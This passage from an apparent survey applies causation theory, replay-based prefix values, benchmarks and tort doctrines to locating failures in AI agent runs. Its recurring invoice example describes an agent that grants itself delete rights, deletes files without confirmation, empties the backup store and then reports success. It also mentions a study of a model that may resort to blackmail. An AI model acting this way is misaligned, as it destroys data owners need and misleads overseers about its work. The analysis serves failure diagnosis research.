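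One approach starts from what was necessary for the harm, and the other from what was sufficient for it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that Halpern's definition does not separately require sufficiency. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defends a definition based on sufficiency and counts dozens of earlier attempts to improve on Pearl's account. The two approaches can give the same answer for the midnight script, which is that the agent's steps are causes and the script is not.

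### Degrees of responsibility and blame

None of these definitions ranks the causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for this. The *degree of responsibility* of an event is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where *k* is the least number of other changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already critical and has a degree of 1.

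In the original invoice example, the loss depends on each of steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 without any other change. All four have a degree of 1, so the measure doesn't help an annotator choose among them. With the midnight script, the degree falls to 1/2 if the script has to be cancelled, because that is one change. If it is enough to hold *M* at its actual value of 0, nothing has changed, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1 again. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity for Suzy, and get 1/2 by ruling out the situation in which Billy throws accurately but misses. Du and Chen count frozen variables as well as changed ones, which also gives 1/2.

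These degrees need not add up to 1. Steps 5 and 6 were both needed for the loss, so each gets 1, and a training method that added the degrees would count the same loss twice. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises a further objection. Suppose three agents contributed to a loss that would have been avoided if the third and at least one of the other two had acted differently. Each agent belongs to a pair that could have prevented the loss, so each gets 1/2, even though the third agent belongs to both pairs. The paper instead uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. In this example, it gives the third agent 2/3 and each of the others 1/6.

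The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one of the ten rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

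Unlike responsibility, blame can distinguish between the steps of the invoice run. If at step 5 the agent plans to remove both copies and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company needs the folder, its degree of blame for the deletion is 0.1. If it then sees from the backup store's file list that the files are current invoices and empties the store anyway, its degree of blame for step 6 is 1. An annotator may still object that the agent should have checked before step 5. Chockler and Halpern allow for this, using the example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor knew, but high when judged by what a doctor should have known.

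### Whether causes carry along a chain

People often look for the origin of a failure by working backwards, from the loss to the deletion that caused it, then to whatever caused the deletion, and so on to the start. This method is reliable only if causation is *transitive*, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third.

A much-discussed counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on unharmed. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But it seems wrong to call the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, since without it there would have been no danger.

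Lewis, whose account of causal chains requires transitivity, replied that the intuition is mistaken. He argued that because boulders usually stop people from continuing their walks, it is hard to accept that this boulder helped cause the hiker to continue by making the hiker duck. Others have tried to remove the apparent counterexamples by describing the events more exactly. In a case due to Douglas Ehring, potassium salts turn a flame purple, and the flame then sets fire to something nearby. L. A. Paul replies that the salts caused the flame's colour, while the flame's contact with the material caused the fire, so the two links do not form a single causal chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply does not work for the boulder.

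A theory that handles preemption without causal chains can give up transitivity. Under Halpern's definition, the boulder is a cause of the hiker's ducking, and the ducking is a cause of the hiker's walking on, but the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's walking on. Without the boulder, the hiker walks on whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

Something similar can happen in an agent's run. Suppose a setting the agent reads at step 4 makes it choose one of two deletion tools, and either tool would have removed the folder. The setting caused the choice of tool, and the use of that tool caused the deletion, but a different setting would have led to the same loss. An annotator who works backwards link by link could blame the setting, so it is safer to test each candidate directly against the final harm.

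### Normality

In everyday judgements, people rarely treat all causes alike. If a gardener fails to water somebody's flowers and the flowers die, people blame the gardener. The flowers would also have survived if the Queen had watered them, but nobody calls her failure to do so a cause, because only the gardener was supposed to water them.

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock build this into the definition by comparing how normal situations are. A counterfactual situation can establish that an event is a cause only if the situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. This rules out step 1 as a cause in the invoice example, because an agent that tidied a disk without first looking at its contents would be behaving less normally than the real one. Step 5 still counts as a cause, because asking for confirmation and leaving the folder alone if refused would have been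 more normal than deleting it without asking.

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer object that no single, well-defined notion of normality can do what these theories require of it. "Normal" can mean frequent, permitted by a rule or morally acceptable, and these can conflict. If the agent skips the confirmation on every job, skipping it is normal in the first sense but not in the second. Blanchard and Schaffer think that better models can remove many of the problem cases, and that the rest reflect a bias in human judgement, because alternatives to unusual events come to mind more easily. One possible reply accepts that the standard of normality depends on the purpose. Hitchcock argues that people care about causes because they want to know where to intervene, so it makes sense for their concept of a cause to favour some causes over others.

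Purpose-dependence may be acceptable for labels, since whoever commissions them can state which rules count. But appealing to normality can also undermine the Halpern–Pearl argument that the deletion was a cause in the midnight script case. That argument relied on a situation in which the script is scheduled, finds a copy and leaves it alone. Scripts do not normally behave like that, and if an annotator excludes the situation as abnormal, the argument no longer holds.

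### Agents that would have made the mistake later

The standard examples involve one or two actions. An agent in a long run also reacts to what has happened so far, and Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this creates new difficulties. (The processes in the title are a formal model of several agents that act in turn or together, each seeing only part of the situation.)

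In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes the second if the water is not yet poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. The first poisoning alone fails the but-for test, because without it the assassin would have poisoned the water at the second chance. It passes only when paired with *not* poisoning the water at the second chance.

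The invoice agent could behave in the same way. Suppose it deleted the folder at step 5 and reported success at step 7, but would have deleted the folder at step 7 if it had not already done so. To save the invoices, somebody would have to prevent the deletion at step 5 and also have the agent report success at step 7, as it actually did. Under the but-for test, the harmless report is therefore part of the cause.

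Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by considering what information the agent acted on. They first find a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have averted the outcome. An action in the set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the changed run. Otherwise it is a background condition. At step 7 of the changed run, the agent would have seen that the folder was still there, so the report is a background condition and the deletion at step 5 is the cause.

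The Halpern–Pearl definition also identifies the first poisoning as the cause in the assassin example, but it differs from the new definition in other cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who has been watching poisons the wine. Under Halpern–Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. Under the new definition, only the poisoning is a cause, because changing it alone would have saved the victim, while if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

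Repeated mistakes also distort the degree of responsibility. In the version that counts background conditions, an assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. An agent could therefore halve its responsibility by being more persistent. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting the agent's own background actions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

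They tested how often these problems arise in a card game for two teams of two, using 50 games at each of five sizes. In one five-round game that ended 0–0, they found 19 combinations of a cause and a set of changes that would have won it. In games with six rounds, where the two players under study took 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included at least two actions among the causes in half the games. When they corrected for violations of their two conditions, the largest change in the players' combined degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method.

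Later work reduces the computation this approach needs and makes its results more informative. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search for causes with a tree search that samples promising changes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an action's effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the world. In the invoice example, better later decisions could have made up for the false belief at step 2, because it causes harm only through the agent's later actions. They could not have made up for emptying the backup store at step 6, which changes the world directly.

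Du and Chen extend the causal model to omissions by giving each required but missing action its own variable. In the example of the expired security certificate, the missing renewal can then be a cause even though none of the agent's steps is one.

The record alone may not be enough for any of these calculations, as with the hidden coin that chose between actions A and B. Triantafyllou and colleagues assumed that they knew every player's policy and every random influence on the game, but annotators of real runs rarely have this information.

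## Replaying a run to find where it was lost

People can sometimes learn by experiment what the record of a software agent's run doesn't show. They restore the files, databases and messages to their state after a given step, restart the same agent from there, and see how the run ends. Because a language model chooses its output partly at random, runs restarted from the same point can end differently. The fraction that end well is an estimate of the agent's chances at that point.

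### Prefix values, drops and shares

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the *prefix value* $V(h_t)$ as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from $h_t$ with the steps it has left. Here $h_t$ is the prefix that ends with step *t*. Before the first step, the prefix value is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, it is 0. Each step has a *drop*, and each drop is a *share* of the total loss:

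$$\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\Delta_t}{V(h_0)} .$$

If we add up the drops over a run of *T* steps, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. On a failed run, this leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t=V(h_0)-V(h_T)=V(h_0),$$

and dividing by $V(h_0)$ shows that the shares sum to 1. A step that improves the agent's prospects has a negative share.

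Suppose restarts of the invoice agent gave the values below, where a run ends well if the invoices are not permanently lost. The value before step 1 is 0.90.

| Step | Value after the step | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the folders | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Trusts the outdated note | 0.50 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 3. Gives itself delete rights | 0.40 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 4. Compresses old logs | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
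| 5. Deletes the folder | 0.20 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 6. Empties the backup store | 0 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 7. Reports success | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The four steps with a drop are the ones that passed the but-for test, but now they carry different amounts of blame. The largest drop is at step 2 and the point of no return is step 6, so an annotator asked where the run was lost could defend either step.

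A drop compares the action the agent took with what this agent does on average at that point. Suppose the run always ends well if the agent doubts the note, and half the time if the agent trusts it. A value of 0.90 before step 2 then means the agent trusts the note in one run out of five, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the agent trusted the note every time, the value would be 0.50 from the start, step 2 would have no drop, and the shares of steps 3, 5 and 6 would rise to 20%, 40% and 40%. So a mistake the agent always makes gets no blame. That is reasonable when deciding whether to restart this agent, because it would only trust the note again, but it is a serious gap for somebody who wants to train the agent out of the habit.

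### Where coding agents lost their tasks

Shen and colleagues measured these values on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. Their main agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and had up to 100 steps per run. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the runs. They studied failures only on the 21 tasks it had solved between two and six times, which gave them 47 failed runs. They excluded the other tasks because an agent that never solves a task has no value to lose, and one that nearly always solves it rarely fails.

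To restore a state, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) and compared every output and changed file with the record, discarding the run at the first mismatch. They then restarted the agent eight times from points five or ten steps apart, narrowed down the intervals where the success rate dropped most, and used up to 32 restarts on each side of the largest drop. This took an average of 331 restarts per run, including those used to test annotators' labels. They defined the point of no return as the earliest step from which they were 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. This point is specific to the agent they tested, and a better controller might still succeed from there.

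They call a failure a "cliff" if one drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and an "erosion" otherwise. The invoice run is an erosion, since its largest drop is 44% of the loss. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions, so in most of these runs a label on any single step would leave out more than half of the loss.

The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, and the action at that step was usually just reading something. In one run, the agent was working on a spacing bug in a plotting library. At step 5 it was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the spacing must be handled elsewhere and searched for a different part, and none of the 32 restarts from there succeeded. The search was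 harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong idea. This fits Shah's claim that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at a different step from the one where it executes it, although Shah tested the method only on artificial models with a known answer.

### Where the labels fell

Shen and colleagues also had four models annotate the failed runs: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3. They used the instructions from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which were to find the earliest error that contributed to the failure. They then repeated the study with a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B.

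| | Qwen3.6-27B agent | Qwen3.5-9B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Restarts | 15,576 | 20,720 |
| Cliffs / erosions | 17 / 30 | 20 / 40 |
| Labels from the four models | 162 | 217 |
| – before the largest drop | 67 | 88 |
| – at the largest drop | 7 | 14 |
| – after it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 72 |
| – after the point of no return | 43 | 43 |
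| Labels on steps with no measured drop | 107 (66%) | 136 (63%) |

The models answered "no mistake" for the remaining runs, 26 times for the larger agent and 23 times for the smaller one.

Only a few labels fell on the largest drop, partly because the largest drop is hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the larger agent's measured curves, it found the right step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. The result about steps with no drop does not depend on locating the largest one, but 16 restarts on each side of a label can only distinguish a drop of about 0.3 from none. Some of the steps with "no drop" may therefore have had a small one. The safer conclusion is that the labels rarely marked a step with a large drop. The measured drop was 0.2 or more at 9 of the 162 labels for the larger agent and at 12 of the 217 for the smaller one.

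The two GPT-6 models tended to label too early, choosing a step that looks like a mistake but did no harm, while GPT-5.5 and o3 tended to label too late. In the spacing example, the agent lost the task at step 6, but three models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, where a test passed.

One person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the larger agent's failed runs, mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing how any of them had ended. The annotator was careful, marking a mistake in only one of the successful runs, and found no mistake in 7 of the failed ones. Of the other 23 labels, 3 fell before the largest drop, 2 at it, 8 after it and 10 after the point of no return. Only 10 labels were on steps with enough restarts on both sides to measure a drop, and 5 of those steps showed no drop. This is too little evidence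 to say whether people are better than models at locating the mistake, but it gives no reason to assume that they are much better.

A label on a step with no drop can still be right, because a habitual mistake can contribute to a failure and still show no drop, as with the outdated note. But most of the time, this agent's chances were the same before and after the labelled step, which matters to anyone who uses such labels to decide when an agent has gone off course.

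### What a restart gains

A controller could use a drop in value as a signal to abandon a run and start again while enough steps remain. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step after which a fresh attempt with the remaining steps has a value at least 0.10 higher than continuing. For the larger agent, they calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. For the smaller agent, restarting at the restart point would raise the rate by 5 points, and restarting at a labelled step would lower it by 3 to 13.

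This comparison favours the measured values because it assumes that a controller using them never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but it counts every false alarm against the model annotators. False alarms were common. Both GPT-6 models reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs by the larger agent. A controller also couldn't run hundreds of restarts to decide whether to restart once, so a practical version would need to estimate the value with little compute.

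Shen and colleagues also carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs by the larger agent that had a restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything, so restarting was the same as continuing. These points existed only because of chance variation in the estimates, and restarting from them brought no gain (26% against 27%). In the other 17 runs, restarts succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing, so restarting after the agent has acted helps more than the overall average suggests.

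### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

Replay can also test a diagnosis by making the proposed correction and seeing whether it works. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. Another model reads a complete failed run, is told that the run failed but not why, and must name one step to change and the action to replace it with. The benchmark restores the state before that step, executes the replacement, and has the original agent continue from there five times without further help.

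Some of those continuations would have succeeded without any correction, so Canale and Soulis also replay the agent's *original* action at the same step, again with five continuations, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. They call the difference *causal repair*. If the replacement leads to success five times out of five and the original action once, the causal repair is 80 percentage points. When they replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A benchmark without this control would have counted those successes in the diagnosis's favour.

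They kept 62 stable failures, meaning that the agent had failed at least two of three new attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. For five of the failures, no model achieved a repair in any continuation. One likely reason is that some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot fix. Across all models, the average repair was only 13.4 points for the 13 failures with three or more kinds of error in the final result.

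Canale and Soulis also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step of every run, while leaving it free to choose the action. Its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. They included this test because always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on several benchmarks that score agreement with labels. That advantage nearly disappears for failures whose decisive step replay can confirm. The last step is still sometimes the right place to intervene. When models chose it freely, the agent went on to succeed in 90% of continuations, mostly because those runs lacked only a final action.

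In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one with the original email. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order it had skipped, which raised successes from none to three out of five. Another model changed the refund amount at step 42, after which successes fell from three out of five to none. These figures are rough because each score comes from only five continuations, but they show that a run can have more than one good repair point and that a step right next to one can be a bad choice.

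A repair point therefore need not be the cause of the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the company's policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund repairs the run. In the invoice run, replacing step 6 with a closer look at the backup files might save the invoices, even though the trouble began with the note at step 2. Causal repair gives full credit to both answers, which is enough for an operator who needs a working correction but not for a developer who wants to know why the agent fails.

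In a version of the same benchmark where models supervise a run as it happens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower than when it explained the same failures afterwards.

### When a run cannot be replayed exactly

All of this depends on restoring the state the agent was in. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 74% of the runs they tried for the larger agent and 72% for the smaller one. The rest usually failed because they printed something unpredictable, such as a random token. These were coding tasks in isolated containers, which are among the easiest environments to restore. An agent that has sent real emails or moved real money has made changes that nobody can undo for a second attempt, let alone for 331 attempts.

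A restored state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In an experiment from *Returning to Development States* (2026), agents took over a half-finished task that involved a database. They finished it in four of five runs when they started from a full snapshot of the machine, but never when they started from the code changes alone, which did not include the database. Somebody who restored only the code would have estimated the value at that point as near 0 instead of near 0.8.

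Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a less obvious omission: their snapshots did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. They took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies of each state behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Restoring the random-number position removed every difference. Comparing copies with each other is therefore not a sufficient check, and they want researchers to report how often a restored run matches the original.

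Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were only in printed text about when a login expired.

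How much this matters depends on the question. A prefix value is a probability, so restarts need to follow the right probabilities but not the exact path of the original run. In the experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the final result was the same in every case despite differences along the way. Asking whether *this* run would have ended well with one action changed requires a much closer match to the original.

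### From failed tasks to harm

Prefix values also depend on how many steps the agent has left. For ten runs of each agent, Shen and colleagues repeated the first round of restarts with the full 100 steps instead of only those remaining. The largest drop in value moved later in four of the ten runs for the larger agent and in all ten for the smaller one, whose restarts ran out of steps 58% of the time. Some drops that look like bad decisions therefore only reflect the agent having fewer steps left. If the outcome were harm instead of failure, running out of steps would often count in the agent's favour, because an agent that stops before deleting anything has done no damage.

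Neither study measures harm. Shen and colleagues count a run as failed when the repaired software does not pass its tests, but an agent could pass the tests while doing something dangerous. *ReplayRCA* comes closer, since many of its failures involve wrong refunds, but it also counts a missing email as a failure. The definitions can easily be adapted by replacing "success" with "no harm", though somebody has to write a check for it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) apply a related method to a scenario in which a language model may resort to blackmail. They cut off the model's written reasoning after a given sentence and let the model continue from there many times. Because a model can repeat a removed sentence, they also had to count how many attempts it takes before an idea stops coming back. They did not have to restore an environment, since their method restarts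 only the text.

The value may drop later in runs that end in harm, because harm is usually rarer than failure. If an agent destroys data in one run out of a thousand, its value starts at 0.999 and will probably stay near 1 until shortly before the damage, since most restarts from earlier points end well. For this reason, Shen and colleagues avoided tasks that the agent nearly always solves. Even so, 9 of the smaller agent's 60 failures had their largest drop at the last step, and most of those runs had started with a high chance of success. For rare harms, the largest drop may therefore often fall on the harmful action or just before it, even when the agent had been careless for much longer.

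## Proximate cause and intervening acts in law

Courts also have to choose among several causes of the same harm. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant was careless and that the harm would not have happened but for that carelessness. Lawyers call the second requirement *factual causation*, and it sets no limit on how far back a cause can be. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a set of teaching materials, gives the example of a driver who backs into a surgeon's car. The surgeon reaches the hospital late, so a less experienced doctor treats a patient and perhaps makes a mistake. If the patient dies as a result, the driver's carelessness is a but-for cause of the death, but it is far from obvious that the driver should pay for it.

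The factual causes of the missing invoices include the agent's steps, the writing of the outdated note and the founding of the company. Courts therefore apply a second test, *proximate cause*, which limits the causes that count for liability. Despite the name, a proximate cause need not be the nearest one in space or time. Nobody can sue a software agent, so suppose the agent is a human contractor and the company is suing.

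### Direct and foreseeable consequences

In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores carelessly let a board fall into the hold of a ship. The board struck a spark, which ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Some damage from a falling board was foreseeable, but the spark was not. The English Court of Appeal still held the charterers, who were legally responsible for the stevedores, liable for the loss of the whole ship, because the fire was a *direct* result of the carelessness.

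*Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) treats whether a cause is direct as a matter of physical fact, and compares two English stabbing cases. In *Smith* (1959), people dropped the victim twice on the way to treatment, and a medical officer then gave him the wrong treatment. He was still bleeding from the stab wound when he died, so the stabbing was a direct cause. In *Jordan* (1956), the wound had largely healed when hospital staff gave the victim a drug he was known not to tolerate. The wound played no part in the medical explanation of his death, even though he would not have been in hospital without it.

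An old cause can therefore still count if its effect persists. In the invoice run, the folder is still missing when the agent empties the backup store, so the deletion at step 5 resembles the open wound. If staff had instead restored the folder to a different disk, and that disk had failed a month later, the deletion would resemble the healed wound, even though the invoices would have survived without it.

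The Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961) rejected the *Polemis* rule. The case is better known as *The Wagon Mound*, after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away. The works manager there stopped all welding, made enquiries, and let it resume once he concluded it was safe. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf and set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

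On that finding, the operators were not liable in negligence for the fire. The Privy Council held that a careless person is liable only for the *kind* of damage a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but that foreseeable damage did not make the operators liable for the unforeseeable fire. The result depends heavily on evidence about what people could have known. In a second case about the same fire, decided in 1966 on different evidence, the Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a real risk of fire.

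In the 1961 judgment, the Privy Council also warned against hindsight. A judge in the court below had thought that an ordinary person, asked afterwards, would name the oil spill as the cause of the fire without hesitation. The Privy Council considered this irrelevant: "After the event even a fool is wise." An annotator who has read to the end of a run is in the same position as that ordinary person. Under a test of foresight, the agent is to blame for deleting an unchecked folder at step 5, because a reasonable agent would realise that somebody might need the contents. It is not to blame for listing the folders at step 1, because nobody would expect that to lead to the loss of the company's invoices.

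### Victims and risks

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) concerned which victims a defendant is liable to. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, standing further along the platform. She sued the railway and lost, because Judge Cardozo held that it had no duty of care towards somebody it could not have expected to endanger. Judge Andrews dissented and, as Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause* explains, treated the problem as one of proximate cause rather than duty.

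Cardozo's rule helps more in distinguishing between victims than between the agent's steps. A careless deletion would foreseeably harm the company, whichever step we consider, but not an employee who had secretly stored the only copy of some family photographs in the invoice folder.

The most useful rule for labelling comes from Section 29 of the Third Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law, which judges often follow. The rule limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Lawyers call this the *risk rule*, or *harm within the risk*. In a 2021 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Anthony Sebok illustrates it with an adult who carelessly gives a loaded handgun to a child, who drops it and breaks somebody's toe. Giving the child the gun was careless because the child might shoot somebody, not because guns are heavy,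 so the adult is not liable for the broken toe. *The Causal Mechanism Theory of Legal Causation* proposes a similar test, in which conduct is a proximate cause only if it does harm through the mechanism that made it dangerous.

The risk rule still leaves three candidates. Step 5 passes because the company requires confirmation so that nobody deletes files that are still in use, and the agent deleted such files. Step 2 also passes, since relying on an old note is careless when the note may be out of date. So does step 6, since a backup store may hold the only copy of something.

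The risk rule is more selective when a step was wrong for a reason unrelated to the harm. Suppose the company forbids the compression tool that the agent used at step 4 because the tool slows other people's work. The slowdown delays the deletion until a colleague who would have stopped it has gone home. Step 4 breaks a rule and passes the but-for test, so an annotator looking for "the violation that caused the loss" could easily choose it. Under the risk rule, step 4 is not a proximate cause, because the ban on the tool had nothing to do with protecting files.

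### When somebody else acts later

Suppose the agent stops after deleting the folder, and an administrator empties the backup store that evening. The administrator might carelessly ignore a warning that the store holds the only copy of some files, or might know this and want to hurt the company. Lawyers call the administrator's action an *intervening act*, or in Latin *novus actus interveniens*. If it relieves the agent of liability, it is a *superseding cause*.

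In 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré gave the best-known account of when a later event breaks the causal chain between an act and a harm. They wanted to describe how people ordinarily distinguish a cause from a background condition. As *Causation Outside the Law* explains, they argued that legal judgements about causation rest on this everyday notion. On their account, a free, deliberate act by another person breaks the chain, and so does a sufficiently abnormal event. If one person drops a cigarette in some brambles and another pours petrol on the embers, the first person did not cause the resulting fire.

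Hart and Honoré argue that a merely careless act does not break the causal chain, because the careless person did not intend the harm. In a 1937 Pennsylvania case, a driver broke someone's hip and a doctor then treated the fracture badly. The doctor's negligence did not relieve the driver of liability. But in a 1918 Massachusetts case, a surgeon mixed up two hernia patients and operated on the wrong side, and the court held that this did break the chain. Hart and Honoré explain the difference by classing the surgeon's mistake as highly abnormal. In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Shapiro (2021) find both explanations forced, because the doctor in the first case acted freely, if incompetently, and serious stupidity is not contrary to human nature.

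On Hart and Honoré's principles, the spiteful administrator alone caused the permanent loss, and the agent is responsible only for the missing folder. In the case of the careless administrator, the agent is still a cause of the permanent loss. But a later deliberate crime does not always relieve the person who acted earlier of responsibility. One court held a hotel liable when a burglar took jewellery from a safe that the hotel had left unlocked, because the purpose of locking a safe is to stop thieves. Similarly, if the company had told the agent to protect the folder because a resentful administrator might destroy the backups, the administrator's spite would not excuse the agent.

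Section 34 of the Third Restatement extends this reasoning to cases where a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributed to the harm. As in section 29, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Foreseeable intervening acts usually fall within those risks. A Colorado appeal court, whose reasoning the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) summarises, held that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the foreseeable risks. The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) involved a natural force. Wind blew a trampoline from a garden onto a country road, where a motorist came upon it and crashed. The Iowa court reversed a lower court's decision to dismiss the claim without a trial.

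Deleting a folder without confirmation is risky partly because backups do not last forever. The risk that made step 5 wrong therefore includes a careless administrator clearing the backups, but it does not usually include sabotage.

### Last clear chance

Courts once gave special weight to who had the last chance to prevent the harm. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had tied its forefeet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon travelling too fast ran it over. Claimants whose carelessness had contributed to the harm then normally recovered nothing, but the court let the owner recover because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. This became the doctrine of *last clear chance*, which let a careless claimant recover in full if the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the harm.

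The company that left the outdated note in place resembles the donkey's owner, and the agent resembles the driver, because the agent could still have looked at the files before deleting them. If the company's own administrator emptied the backup store despite a warning, the company had the last chance to prevent the permanent loss and would bear that loss itself.

The last clear chance doctrine is the legal rule closest to the last preventable step, but it also requires that the person who could still have prevented the harm knew of the danger or could have discovered it by taking ordinary care. If the administrator was carrying out a routine monthly clearance with no warning on the screen, they had a chance to save the invoices, but not a clear one.

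*Comparative fault*, under which a court divides the loss by each side's share of the fault, largely displaced last clear chance. Last clear chance had softened an older rule that left careless claimants with nothing. Once courts could divide the loss, they no longer needed that exception, and putting the whole loss on the last person to act looked as arbitrary as putting it all on the claimant. Suppose the company lost £100,000 and was 30% at fault for the outdated note. It would recover nothing under the older rule, £100,000 under last clear chance and £70,000 under comparative fault. In the United States, last clear chance survives mainly in the few places that still bar careless claimants. According to Sebok, the Third Restatement's drafters also cite comparative responsibility as a reason why superseding causes matter less than they used to.

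### Where the rules disagree

The table shows who would be held responsible for the permanent loss of the invoices under each rule, assuming that the administrator works for the company.

| Rule | The agent empties the backup store | A careless administrator empties it | A spiteful administrator empties it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness (*Polemis*) | The agent, for every careless step | Probably the administrator | The administrator |
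| Foreseeability (*Wagon Mound*) | The agent, at least for steps 5 and 6 | Both, if the agent should expect people to clear backups | The administrator, and the agent only if sabotage was foreseeable |
| Free, deliberate act (Hart and Honoré) | The agent | Both | The administrator |
| Harm within the risk (sections 29 and 34) | The agent, for steps 2, 5 and 6 | Both | The administrator, and the agent only if it had to guard against sabotage |
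| Last clear chance | The agent, for step 6 | The administrator | The administrator |
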